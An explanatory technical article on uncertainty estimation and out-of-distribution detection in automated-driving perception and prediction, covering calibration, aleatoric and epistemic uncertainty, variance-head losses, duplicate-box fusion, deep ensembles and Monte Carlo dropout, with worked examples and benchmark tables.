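# Uncertainty estimation and out-of-distribution detection in driving perception and prediction

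## What a driving system can be uncertain about

Uncertainty estimation attaches to each output of the driving software a measure of how wrong that output may be. Out-of-distribution detection identifies inputs that differ from the software's training data. Both matter because automated vehicles rely on neural networks to find other road users and forecast their movements, and these networks can return a wrong answer with a confidence score close to 1. A vehicle that received a reliable warning of possible error could slow down, ask a remote operator for help or stop.

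Developers commonly divide driving software into perception, prediction, planning and control. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement. Perception contains a detector and a tracker. Some systems merge several of the four stages into one network, but the division makes it easier to see where errors start.

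### One pedestrian through the driving software

One example is a pedestrian in dark clothing who approaches an unlit crosswalk at night, 60 metres ahead of the car. *Perception component reference implementation design* describes version 2.0.0 of Autoware, an open-source driving stack, in enough detail to follow this pedestrian from one processing stage to the next.

The detector works on one sensor frame at a time. Autoware's default detector, CenterPoint, is a neural network that processes the point cloud from a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The network sorts the points into cells 0.32 metres wide, so a person is only one or two cells wide, and few pulses return from a person 60 metres away. For each object it detects, the network outputs a class, a three-dimensional box and a confidence score between 0 and 1, which is not necessarily a true probability. The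 class may be wrong, the box may be half a metre off, or the object may not exist.

Each detector then discards objects that score below a threshold. The threshold is 0.35 for the base CenterPoint model, which uses LiDAR, and 0.2 for BEVDet, a camera-only detector in the same stack. CenterPoint would therefore discard a pedestrian detection with a score of 0.3, while BEVDet would keep it. The thresholds set a trade-off between missed objects and false alarms, but neither is an estimate of how often a detection with that score is real. As a partial safeguard, Autoware by default also groups LiDAR points into objects without class labels, and it sends the planner the obstacle points themselves, along with a map of blind spots from which someone could emerge.

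Autoware's tracker, *multi_object_tracker*, links detections across frames by matching new ones to existing tracks. It gives each object an identity and estimates its velocity with an extended Kalman filter. The filter moves the old estimate forward with a motion model, then corrects it toward the new detection, weighting each according to its uncertainty. For this person, the software runs a pedestrian model and a bicycle model side by side so that the track can switch between the two classes. Developers also set in advance, for each detector, whether the tracker should rely on its class, size, orientation and existence probability. This handles uncertainty crudely, because the settings don't change with the weather or light.

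A track carries more information than a detection. *TrackedObjectKinematics*, a message format from the Robot Operating System (ROS, a software framework for robots), holds position, velocity and acceleration, each with a covariance matrix that describes the spread of the estimate in every direction. ROS's *ObjectClassification* adds a class probability, and Autoware also publishes a probability that the object exists. Tracking can also introduce new errors. The tracker may attach a detection to the wrong person, or its velocity estimate may lag when the pedestrian stops. If one detector misses the pedestrian, the tracker continues to publish predicted positions ten times a second, so the planner may briefly receive a position that no sensor has just measured.

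The forecaster uses the track to predict possible futures. Autoware's *Perception component design* describes its output as future paths with probabilities; each alternative path is a mode. For this pedestrian, a crossing mode might have probability 0.7 and a waiting mode 0.3. Much of the prediction depends on assumptions about intention. For example, an older version of Autoware's map-based forecaster treated a person as intending to cross if they moved toward a crosswalk or stopped near one. Autoware also supports a learned forecaster, SIMPL, which outputs a score and a series of positions and velocities for each mode. The two research forecasters that Shah and colleagues compared add a covariance to each mode at each future step. They can therefore represent uncertainty about which path the person will take and, separately, about where on or beside that path the person will be.

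The planner chooses the car's path and speed, and the control stage converts them into steering and braking. In Autoware's *Driving through a crosswalk*, the logic for a crosswalk without a traffic light starts by checking whether a pedestrian is anywhere on it. A yes-or-no check like this treats two pedestrians who passed the earlier thresholds the same, even if one had a score of 0.4 and the other 0.95. Planning also adds uncertainty, because the pedestrian may react to what the car does.

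A driving system can lose information about uncertainty whenever one stage passes its output to the next. According to Shah and colleagues, most automated vehicles do not capture the uncertainty in what they perceive, and most forecasters ignore the uncertainty of earlier stages. Trajectron++, one of the forecasters they tested, takes in an object's motion but no class probabilities, so it cannot distinguish an uncertain pedestrian detection from a certain one.

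### Calibration, sharpness and coverage

Suppose the detector gives the pedestrian a confidence score of 0.6. That score can be read as a probability only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If engineers collect 1,000 night-time detections with scores near 0.6 and about 600 are real pedestrians, the scores in that range are well calibrated. If only 400 are, the detector is overconfident. Calibration is a property of a collection of outputs, so engineers can't judge it from this pedestrian alone.

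Sharpness is how concentrated a predicted distribution is, whether or not it is right. A forecast that places a pedestrian within half a metre of a particular spot in two seconds' time is sharper than one that allows four metres, even if the pedestrian ends up somewhere else. Calibration without sharpness is of little use. If 30% of candidate boxes contain a pedestrian, a detector that gives every box a score of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a pedestrian from a bin. Feng, Harakeh and colleagues (2020), in *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, therefore adopt the standard aim of statistical forecasting, which is to make predictions as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

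Coverage is the share of cases in which a predicted set or interval contains the true value. If a forecaster draws regions that should contain a pedestrian's position 90% of the time, but only 70 of 100 pedestrians end up inside theirs, coverage is 70%. Shah and colleagues describe the calibration of forecasts as the fraction of true futures that fall inside the stated regions. Because coverage is an average, it can hide poor results in the cases that matter most. A forecaster with 95% coverage over 900 daytime cases and 45% over 100 night-time cases has 90% coverage overall.

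### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training data would not remove it. Feng and colleagues give the examples of a distant object with sparse LiDAR reflections and a camera image taken at night, and both apply to the pedestrian at 60 metres. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more suitable training data could reduce it. Feng and colleagues give the example of an object that the training set does not contain.

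A common way to separate the two starts from the idea that many different settings of a network's parameters fit the training data about equally well. Write θ for one such setting, D for the training data, x for the sensor input and y for the answer. Entropy, H, measures how spread out a probability distribution is; for a yes-or-no question it is largest, at 1 bit, when the odds are even. Then:

H[p(y | x, D)] = E[ H[p(y | x, θ)] ] + I(y; θ | x, D)

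On the left is the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual networks, which counts as aleatoric. The second is their disagreement, which counts as epistemic. If every plausible network gives the pedestrian a probability of 0.5, the total is 1 bit and all of it is aleatoric. If half of them give 1 and the other half give 0, the average is again 0.5 and the total again 1 bit, but now all of it is epistemic. (Ensembles and dropout are practical ways of obtaining such a collection of networks.)

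The split is less firm than the equation suggests, partly because it depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with a coin toss, which is random to anyone who sees only a coin but much more predictable to someone who knows its full physical state. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise notes that a richer model can learn structure in what looked like irreducible noise. In the pedestrian example, the uncertainty caused by darkness is irreducible as long as the input is a single camera image, but adding a thermal camera may remove much of it.

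Researchers also disagree about the definitions. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, list seven schools of thought whose principles conflict. Their test case resembles the divided networks above, with two candidate models left, one certain of "yes" and the other certain of "no". Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between models would call it maximal here, while those who define it by how many models remain plausible would call it close to zero, because the data have ruled out all but two. A third group measures closeness to the training data, so it would need to know how much of that data lies nearby. Researchers disagree about aleatoric uncertainty too. When a model is too simple for its task, some count the remaining error as aleatoric because more data would not help that model, while others object that a better model would remove the error. The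 distinction matters in practice because a team that attributes missed night-time pedestrians to sensor noise may never try a better network.

Measurements also cast doubt on the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and others (2024) in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. The supposedly aleatoric estimates were also about as good as the epistemic ones at flagging out-of-distribution inputs. Poor approximations could explain part of this, and the example that Kirchhof and colleagues reproduce comes from image classification, not driving. Still, the results weaken the case for having the vehicle respond separately to each estimate. *The Road to Safety* (2024), a review of uncertainty methods for driving perception, favours the split because it lets engineers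 choose a remedy that fits the cause. The distinction is sensible for that purpose, but it does not guarantee that the two computed values carry independent information.

### Distribution shift and unfamiliar inputs

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a driving system encounters on the road and the data used to train or calibrate it. It takes at least three forms, which degrade different stages of the system.

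- Changed appearance: the same pedestrian produces different sensor data, because of fog, say, or because the manufacturer has fitted a new camera. The detector suffers first.
- Changed content: the mix of objects is different. Feng and colleagues mention the motorised tricycle, common in Asian cities and exceedingly rare in Western Europe. The sensors may work perfectly and the detector may still have no suitable class for it.
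- Changed behaviour: people look the same but act differently. Pedestrians in one city wait for a gap, and in another they step out and expect drivers to brake. Every detection can be right while the forecaster's probabilities are wrong.

A move to a new city often involves all of these at once. It still helps to distinguish them, because a test that examines only camera images is unlikely to reveal that local pedestrians are bolder.

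An input can be called out of distribution only relative to a specified distribution. A foggy image lies outside a training set of clear days but well inside one collected on a foggy coast. *The Road to Safety* reports a formal definition of uncertainty as a function of the average distance between an input and the training samples. To use it, engineers have to choose the reference data, a distance measure and a threshold. Each choice can change whether an input counts as out of distribution. For example, a night photograph of a familiar crossing is far from the daytime photographs in pixel values but perhaps close to them in the features that a network extracts. A network can also handle an unfamiliar input correctly and get a familiar one wrong, and the review warns that distance in feature space may not track the size of the error.

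Confidence scores are a poor substitute for such a test, and the reason lies partly in the softmax, the function that many classifiers use to turn raw class scores z into numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Only the differences between raw scores affect the class probabilities. Raw scores of 8 for "pedestrian" and 3 for "cyclist" give "pedestrian" a probability of 0.993, and so do raw scores of −3 and −8, although the evidence for both classes is weak in the second case. Unless the designers add a class for "none of these", the probabilities of the listed classes must sum to 1.

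Training fixes the boundary between classes only where there are examples, and the network extends that boundary into regions without data. In the common networks built from piecewise-linear units, the raw scores eventually change linearly as an input moves away in a fixed direction, so the gap between them usually keeps growing. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives a softmax score of 0.88 and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. The score therefore reflects which side of the boundary an input falls on and how far it is from the boundary, but not how far it is from the training data. Because real pixel values are limited, strange inputs tend to get high scores but don't always. Many detectors use a separate sigmoid function for each class, which allows low scores for all classes at once but saturates in the same way. The result can be a confident error, meaning a wrong output whose estimated uncertainty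 is too low to trigger caution.

### Operating limits and fallback

Some of the terms for the vehicle's response come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016. The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as road types, weather and time of day, in which the designers intend the system to drive. In J3016, fallback is the response to a system failure that affects driving, or to leaving the operational design domain. Either a human user takes over the driving, or the user or the automated system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is the stable, stopped state it should reach when it cannot continue. People also use "fallback" more loosely for cautious responses to doubt, such as slowing down or asking a remote operator for help. An essay from the Stanford Center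 for Internet and Society (2022) calls "minimal risk condition" ambiguous. The term does leave room for argument, since a car stopped in an unlit traffic lane is stable but still in danger.

The operational design domain differs from the training distribution. Night driving on city streets may be inside the domain while a pedestrian with an umbrella and a long coat resembles nothing in the training set. A clock and a weather report can help show that a vehicle is leaving its domain, but not that a pedestrian is unfamiliar.

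Evaluating an uncertainty signal means checking whether it is accurate on data like the data used to build the system, whether it stays accurate under shift, and whether the vehicle acts on it. Researchers have studied the third question less. *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which used uncertainty estimates to adjust the speed of an autonomous racing car, describes uncertainty as mainly a diagnostic metric that developers rarely build into planning or control. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) adds that existing perception methods do not assess whether resolving a given uncertainty would change the plan. Both papers propose their own remedies, which creates some incentive to stress the gap, but the criticism fits the example of the pedestrian at the crosswalk, where the car may behave the same whether the score is 0.4 or 0.95.

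## How object detectors predict uncertainty for classes and boxes

A standard object detector outputs a box without estimating how accurate its position is. For the pedestrian at the crosswalk, the confidence score concerns only whether a person is there, so the planner can't distinguish a box that is off by ten centimetres from one that is off by a metre. A probabilistic detector outputs a probability for each class and a probability distribution for the box. Most probabilistic detectors are ordinary detectors with a few added parts.

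### Where the additions go

Feng and colleagues divide a detector into a base network, a detection head and a post-processing stage. The base network, or backbone, turns the camera image or point cloud into feature maps, which are grids of numbers that summarise each region. The head uses these features to predict class scores and box parameters for many candidate locations. Several neighbouring candidates usually cover the same object, so post-processing removes or merges the duplicates.

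Designers can add uncertainty estimates at each of these points. In the backbone or the head, they can use dropout or several trained copies of the network and measure how much the outputs disagree. In the head, they can add an output layer, called the variance head, that predicts a variance for each box parameter. In post-processing, they can combine the duplicate detections or use the spread among them as a measure of uncertainty.

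Class scores need the fewest changes. Developers commonly train them with cross-entropy, a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct class. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, 0.6 gives 0.51, and 0.01 gives 4.61. Training therefore already pushes the network to lower its score when examples are ambiguous. Some designs also predict a variance for each raw class score, then draw many random raw scores, apply the softmax to each draw and average the results. For two classes with a gap of 2 between their raw scores, a variance of 4 on each score lowers the averaged probability from 0.88 to about 0.73. Feng and colleagues found that this step did not improve class probabilities on familiar data and gave mixed results on other datasets, so they advise against the added complexity.

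They reach the opposite conclusion for boxes, where the ordinary output contains no uncertainty at all.

### The Gaussian loss

The training labels for a variance head contain the true box but not the right amount of uncertainty. Designers get around this by scoring the whole predicted distribution against the label. For one box parameter y, such as the distance to the pedestrian, the network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ². If the errors are Gaussian, the probability density at the label is:

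p(y | x) = 1/√(2πσ²) · exp(−(y − μ)² / (2σ²))

Write r for the error y − μ and take the negative logarithm:

−log p = r²/(2σ²) + ½ log σ² + ½ log 2π

The last term is constant and has no effect on training, which leaves the loss:

L = r²/(2σ²) + ½ log σ²

The first term grows when the error is large compared with the predicted variance, and the second grows with the variance, so predicting a high variance everywhere does not minimise the loss. For an error of 1 metre, a variance of 0.25 gives a loss of 2 − 0.69 = 1.31, a variance of 1 gives 0.50, and a variance of 4 gives 0.125 + 0.69 = 0.82. Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero shows that the loss is lowest when σ² = r².

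The network has no access to its error r on the road. During training, it processes many distant pedestrians with only a few LiDAR points each, and its errors on them vary. For inputs that the network can't distinguish, the variance that minimizes the total loss is the average of r². The network therefore learns to predict the typical squared error for each kind of input, even though the labels contain no uncertainty values.

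The loss also changes how the network learns the box itself. The gradient with respect to μ is proportional to r/σ², so for the same error, an example with a variance of 4 has one sixteenth of the influence of an example with a variance of 0.25. This makes training less sensitive to noisy examples. Feng and colleagues note that researchers have mainly used predicted box variances to improve detection accuracy. However, the network can reduce its loss on hard examples by raising the variance without improving the box.

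The head usually outputs s = log σ², which can take any value while the variance stays positive, and the loss becomes ½(r²e^(−s) + s). *Not All Uncertainty Matters* uses such a head, and *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) uses one for three-dimensional detectors.

A variance head estimates uncertainty only for the boxes a detector outputs, so a pedestrian that the detector misses gets no variance estimate.

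### How the training can go wrong

In the example above, a variance four times too small added 0.81 to the loss, and a variance four times too large added only 0.32. The imbalance grows quickly further out. Harakeh and Waslander (2021), in *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors*, argue that it leads detectors to predict wide distributions whether or not the box is right. As an alternative they propose the energy score:

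ES = E‖Z − y‖ − ½ E‖Z − Z′‖

Here Z and Z′ are random draws from the predicted distribution and y is the true value. The first term is the average distance from the draws to the truth, and the second subtracts half the average distance between two draws. A distribution therefore gets credit for placing probability near the true box, even if little of it falls exactly there. For a single box parameter with an error of 1 metre, the two losses compare as follows:

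| Stated standard deviation (m) | Gaussian loss | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.7 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 2.31 | 2.38 |

The Gaussian loss penalizes a standard deviation that is far too small more heavily than one that is far too large, while the energy score does the opposite.

Harakeh and Waslander added variance heads to three detectors and trained them on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They measured mean average precision, the standard accuracy measure for detectors, which ignores the predicted variance. DETR, a transformer-based detector, scored 37.1% when trained with the Gaussian loss and 40.0% with the energy score. RetinaNet scored about one percentage point lower with the Gaussian loss, and Faster R-CNN hardly changed. The drop was larger for detectors that used more poorly placed boxes in training. DETR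 used the most, and it learned the widest distributions because the Gaussian loss heavily penalizes a poorly placed box with a small variance.

For badly placed boxes, the wide distributions from DETR's Gaussian training fitted slightly better than those from training with the energy score. Harakeh and Waslander still prefer the energy score because well-placed boxes were at least twice as common. That is reasonable for average quality, but the badly placed boxes may matter most in driving.

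The variance head can be overconfident about boxes worse than those it was trained on. RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN learn mainly from candidates whose intersection over union with the true box (the shared area divided by the combined area) is between 0.5 and 0.9. Below 0.5, their predicted uncertainty fell as the boxes got worse, so a badly placed box could look more certain than a mediocre one. DETR trains on the full range of overlaps, and its uncertainty rose steadily with the error.

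Variance heads are meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, but in the same experiments unfamiliar data also affected their estimates. Box uncertainty for false detections was highest in images that contained none of the training classes, whichever loss Harakeh and Waslander used. The difference was between whole distributions of detections, so it does not show that the variance would identify a particular unfamiliar object.

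Later evidence on the choice of loss is mixed. Beemelmanns and colleagues trained three-dimensional detectors on nuScenes, a driving dataset from Boston and Singapore, and measured the average gap between stated and actual coverage. For the box centre, the gap with a camera detector was 4.4 percentage points under the Gaussian loss and 6.9 under the energy score. With a LiDAR detector, it was 4.7 under the Gaussian loss and 3.4 under the energy score. The Gaussian loss did better on box size with both sensors. Detection accuracy was the same with either loss, so the drop in accuracy that Harakeh and Waslander saw is not inevitable. Recalibrating each object class separately after training narrowed the gaps under the Gaussian loss.

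*Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) assumes that a team cannot change a detector once it has tuned the model to meet safety requirements. Adding a variance head would require new layers and a new loss, and the team would have to repeat much of the tuning. The paper therefore argues for estimating box uncertainty from outside the finished model.

### Other distributions for the box

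The Gaussian loss squares the error, so a few extreme errors can dominate training. A Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Its loss, again without the constant, is |r|/b + log b, where b is the predicted scale. With σ² = 1 and b = 1, an error of 5 metres gives a loss of 12.5 under the Gaussian and 5 under the Laplace. Feng and colleagues list detectors that use each distribution, and some that combine them.

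Heading needs separate treatment because angles wrap around. A predicted heading of 179° and a true heading of −179° differ by 2°, but an ordinary Gaussian would count 358°. The von Mises distribution, a rough equivalent of the Gaussian on a circle, avoids this. If Δ is the angular error and κ the predicted concentration, the loss is:

L = log I₀(κ) − κ cos Δ

I₀, a modified Bessel function, keeps the total probability at 1. A large κ means a narrow distribution, for which κ is approximately 1/σ². Beemelmanns and colleagues use a von Mises head, and its output was the least well calibrated part of their boxes. Under the Gaussian-type training, the coverage gap was 11.4 percentage points for the camera detector and 14.6 for the LiDAR detector. This may partly be because a distribution with a single peak cannot represent a car whose axis is clear but whose front and rear look alike.

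Some papers describe their training as minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This is often the same loss under another name. Beemelmanns and colleagues show that if the label is a single certain value, minimising the divergence yields the loss r²/(2σ²) + ½ log σ². The loss differs only if the label has its own variance, τ². The first term then becomes (r² + τ²)/(2σ²), and the σ² that minimises the loss can't fall below τ². Feng and colleagues report that this form makes training more stable.

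### What independent Gaussians miss

Most detectors with a variance head assume that the errors in a box's parameters are independent. Feng and colleagues warn that this assumption fails especially for occluded objects. For example, if a van hides the rear end of a parked car, an error in the car's estimated length can also shift its estimated center.

Suppose the front bumper is clearly visible, but the detector's estimate of the car's length has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. Because the front is fixed, each extra metre of length moves the centre back by half a metre, so the centre has a standard deviation of 0.25 metres. The errors in length and centre are perfectly correlated, and accounting for this gives a standard deviation of 0 for the front bumper and 0.5 metres for the hidden rear. If the detector instead treats the errors as independent, it gets 0.35 metres for both ends,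 which is too high for the front and too low for the rear.

A full covariance matrix Σ keeps the correlation. For a vector of errors **r**, the loss is:

L = ½ **r**ᵀΣ⁻¹**r** + ½ log det Σ

A three-dimensional box with a centre, three dimensions and a heading has 7 variances, but its full covariance matrix has 28 distinct entries, so the network has more to learn. Even with a full covariance matrix, a Gaussian has only one peak. If a hidden vehicle could be either a short car or a long pickup, the Gaussian puts its highest probability on a length in between that may fit neither. A mixture of several Gaussians can represent both, and according to Feng and colleagues, a 2020 detector that predicted such mixtures with full covariances outperformed the simpler versions on two-dimensional boxes. Another design predicts the uncertainty of the box's eight corners instead of its centre and dimensions.

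The simpler assumption that box parameters are independent remains common. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* gives each parameter an independent variance for computational efficiency and enlarges the safety envelope around an object as the variance grows. For the half-hidden car, this envelope could be too large at the front and too small at the rear.

### Merging duplicate boxes

The standard way to remove duplicates is non-maximum suppression. It keeps the box with the highest confidence score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a threshold, and repeats with the remaining boxes. It does not use the predicted variances. Suppose one candidate places the pedestrian at 20.0 metres with a score of 0.9 and a variance of 1, and another at 20.6 metres with a score of 0.8 and a variance of 0.25. Non-maximum suppression keeps the 20.0-metre box and discards the more precise one. Some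 detectors reduce this problem by ranking boxes on position uncertainty as well as score, or by adjusting the overlap threshold to the uncertainty.

Bayesian fusion combines the duplicates instead. In its simplest form it treats each box as an independent measurement and weights it by the inverse of its variance:

1/σ² = Σ 1/σᵢ²,  μ = σ² Σ μᵢ/σᵢ²

The two candidates above have weights of 1 and 4. Their fused position is 20.48 metres, and the fused variance is 0.2, which is lower than either candidate's variance.

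Feng and colleagues compared the two approaches in the same RetinaNet detector on driving images. Fusion improved the average negative log-likelihood of the boxes, the measure behind the Gaussian loss, from 15.3 to 13.1. It also made box uncertainty more useful for telling real detections from false ones, where a threshold on box uncertainty did little better than guessing with the other methods they tested. Fusion slowed the detector from about 15 frames per second to just under 10 on their hardware.

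Duplicate boxes come from the same sensor frame and largely the same features, so they tend to share errors. Simple fusion doesn't account for this. It would combine ten boxes with a variance of 0.25 each into one with a variance of 0.025, although the sensor took no new measurement. *UncertaintyTrack* (Lee and Waslander, 2024) uses covariance intersection, a technique for combining estimates whose correlation is unknown. It takes a weighted average of the inverse variances instead of summing them, so combining the same ten boxes gives a variance of 0.25. This is more cautious, and probably closer to the truth when the boxes draw on almost the same evidence.

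A detector can also skip the variance head and use the spread among duplicate boxes as the variance. In tests by Feng and colleagues, this gave a negative log-likelihood above 2,400, compared with about 15 with a variance head. They attribute the failure to small clusters, boxes that are not independent and sensitivity to outliers. When the duplicates agree closely on a wrong position, the variance is tiny and r²/(2σ²) becomes very large.

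### When clustering merges neighbours

Newer detectors, such as DETR and its successors, avoid much of the duplicate problem. They use a set of learned object queries, each of which can detect one object, and training matches each labelled object to a single query, so they do not need non-maximum suppression. *An Uncertainty-aware DETR Enhancement Framework for Object Detection* (2025) notes that earlier ways of estimating position uncertainty suited convolutional detectors and did not carry over directly to query-based ones, and it derives confidence intervals for the boxes that query-based detectors predict. Harakeh and Waslander had already added a variance head to DETR, so the difficulty is not fundamental.

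The merging problem also arises when a system produces several complete sets of detections for one frame, as ensembles and dropout do. The software must decide which boxes in the different sets describe the same object. Suppose two people stand half a metre apart and each of six runs detects both. If the clustering step groups all twelve boxes together, it produces a single detection midway between the two people, with a standard deviation of 0.25 metres. The system loses one pedestrian, and the standard deviation reflects the distance between the two people rather than uncertainty about where either one is.

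Beemelmanns and colleagues had this problem on nuScenes, where small objects such as traffic cones and barriers often stand close together. Their clustering grouped adjacent boxes, and the camera detector's mean average precision fell from 38.3% to 33.2% with a deep ensemble and to 36.9% with dropout. They tried several distance measures and thresholds and doubled the number of runs, but none of this solved the problem. They suggest that earlier work succeeded partly because it used KITTI, an older driving dataset with less crowded scenes, and tested on only three classes.

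Yang, Popović and colleagues (2026), in *GroupEnsemble*, saw the same effect in two-dimensional images of city streets. Their detector produced five sets of detections, but some clusters contained more than five boxes because one set had detected an object twice or the algorithm had joined two nearby objects. They tried allowing at most one box from each set in a cluster, but results got slightly worse because the repeated detections then formed their own clusters and became false positives. They went back to unrestricted clustering, and their method still improved overall detection quality. Anyone relying on such a variance for crowded pavements therefore needs to check how the software formed the clusters.

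### What camera and LiDAR uncertainty respond to

If a variance head works, its output should rise when the sensor provides less information. Feng and colleagues tested this in 2020 on cars from KITTI, using two-dimensional boxes from a camera-based RetinaNet and bird's-eye-view boxes from ProbPIXOR, a LiDAR detector. They divided each box's uncertainty by its size, then calculated how the result correlated with distance and with KITTI's three levels of occlusion (fully visible, partly occluded and largely occluded). A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

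| Detector | Box uncertainty and distance | Box uncertainty and occlusion | Class uncertainty and distance | Class uncertainty and occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.090 | 0.485 | 0.223 | 0.147 |
| LiDAR | 0.551 | 0.126 | 0.510 | 0.158 |

This pattern fits how the sensors work. LiDAR returns become sparser with distance, so faraway cars are harder to locate and classify. In a camera image, a nearer object often hides part of a car, and the detector must estimate the position of the hidden edge. Seen from above, the two objects usually don't overlap.

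These are early results from one dataset, one object class and one detector per sensor. The comparison is also uneven, because a two-dimensional image box contains no estimate of distance. The camera detector's box uncertainty therefore doesn't include uncertainty about how far away a car is, and the figure of 0.090 is not evidence that cameras locate distant cars reliably in three dimensions.

Recent query-based detectors predict three-dimensional boxes from camera images, and experiments by Beemelmanns and colleagues allow an indirect comparison. As a baseline, they replaced the variance head with a linear function of distance, fitted separately for each class on held-out data. For the box centre, this baseline left a coverage gap of 2.4 percentage points with the camera detector and 4.7 with the LiDAR detector. Variance heads adjusted on the same held-out data left gaps of 1.7 and 1.5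 points, respectively.

Distance alone worked better for the camera than for LiDAR, the reverse of what the 2020 correlations would suggest. The two measurements differ, since a rule can have good average coverage without identifying which individual boxes are wrong. Still, distance appears to matter a good deal when a camera detector has to estimate depth. The variance heads did better than distance alone, especially with LiDAR, which suggests that they also capture sources of error that distance does not. Occlusion is a plausible source, but the experiment did not isolate it.

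## Estimating what the model does not know: ensembles, dropout and single-pass methods

A variance head learns how large the errors usually are on inputs like those in its training set. For an object unlike anything in that set, the predicted variance is an extrapolation, as is the predicted bounding box. Many methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty therefore measure how much several predictions for the same input differ.

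### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same architecture. Engineers train each one from a different random starting point, with the training examples in a different order, and then run all of them on every sensor frame. Training pushes the networks toward similar outputs where training data are plentiful. Elsewhere, their outputs depend more on the random starting points and tend to diverge. Feng and colleagues note that five networks are usually enough.

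For classes, the software averages the members' probabilities. For boxes, suppose each of M members has a variance head and outputs a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m² for the distance to a car. With μ̄ as the average of the means, the combined variance is:

σ² = (1/M) Σ σ_m² + (1/M) Σ (μ_m − μ̄)²

As in the entropy split, the first term (the average noise the members predict) counts as aleatoric and the second (their disagreement) as epistemic.

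Suppose three ensemble members place the car at 20.0, 20.4 and 21.2 metres, with variances of 0.25, 0.36 and 0.29. The average position is 20.53 metres, and the average variance, which is the noise term, is 0.30. The squared distances from the average position are 0.28, 0.02 and 0.44, and their mean adds 0.25 for disagreement. The total variance is 0.55, which gives a standard deviation of 0.74 metres, compared with 0.55 metres from the noise term alone.

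Three members give only a rough estimate of disagreement. Dividing by M − 1 instead of M, the usual correction for small samples, would raise the second term from 0.25 to 0.37. Agreement is also weak evidence that the answer is right, because the members share their training data, labels and architecture. If all three place the car two metres too close, the second term stays near zero.

An ensemble of five needs five times the training, five times the memory for weights and five runs per frame.

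### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. At each training step, it sets a random selection of the network's units to zero, so the network cannot depend on any one of them. Developers normally switch dropout off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. Using a single set of weights, the software runs the same frame through the network several times with different units set to zero, then averages the outputs and measures their spread with the same formula.

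Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, set out the theory behind this. Ideally, the average would run over the posterior p(θ | D), the probability of each parameter setting θ given the training data D. No one can compute this for a large network. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution q(θ) and brings q as close to it as possible by maximising:

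E_q[log p(D | θ)] − KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ))

The first term favours settings that explain the training data. The second is a KL divergence that penalises distance from a prior distribution p(θ). With dropout, a draw from q is the trained network with some units dropped. Ordinary dropout training approximately maximises the first term, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, stands in for the second. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that calculating the second term exactly is ill-posed for this kind of q, so the link to Bayesian inference is approximate.

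The spread also depends on the dropout rate, which developers often choose by hand. Suppose a unit contributes c to the predicted distance and stays active with probability p, and the software rescales its output to keep the average contribution at c. The variance of its contribution is then c²(1 − p)/p. For the same weights, that is 0.11c² at a dropout rate of 10% and c² at 50%. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) lists this sensitivity among the method's weaknesses and adds that dropout often underestimates epistemic uncertainty because random masks only crudely approximate the posterior.

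Some variants of dropout remove larger pieces of the network. DropBlock removes connected regions of a feature map, since neighbouring features carry much the same information, and stochastic depth skips whole blocks of layers. Müller and colleagues tested both against ordinary dropout on two current detector families, YOLO and RT-DETR. They claim that stochastic depth improves calibration only slightly over dropout.

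### The BDD, KITTI and Lyft benchmark

In 2020, Feng and colleagues compared these methods within one detector, RetinaNet, which they trained on about 70,000 frames from the driving dataset BDD100K. The ensembles had five members, and the dropout versions used ten passes. The dropout rate was 10% because higher rates cut detection accuracy by up to 10%.

The table gives results on BDD's validation images for seven classes of road user. Probability-based detection quality (PDQ) scores class probabilities and box distributions together. Higher PDQ and lower negative log-likelihoods (NLL) are better. The last column converts the frame rate into the distance a car covers between frames at 50 km/h.

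| Method | Mean average precision (%) | PDQ (%) | Class NLL | Box NLL | Frames per second | Metres per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain detector | 28.62 | – | 0.70 | – | 22.01 | 0.6 |
| Spread among duplicate boxes | 26.90 | 18.40 | 0.91 | 2,421.67 | 15.21 | 0.9 |
| Variance head | 28.54 | 33.29 | 0.70 | 15.27 | 14.97 | 0.9 |
| Variance head, Bayesian fusion | 28.65 | 36.55 | 0.70 | 13.06 | 9.75 | 1.4 |
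| Variance head, dropout | 27.51 | 32.34 | 0.74 | 15.36 | 2.61 | 5.3 |
| Variance head, fusion, dropout | 27.60 | 36.02 | 0.75 | 13.03 | 2.21 | 6.3 |
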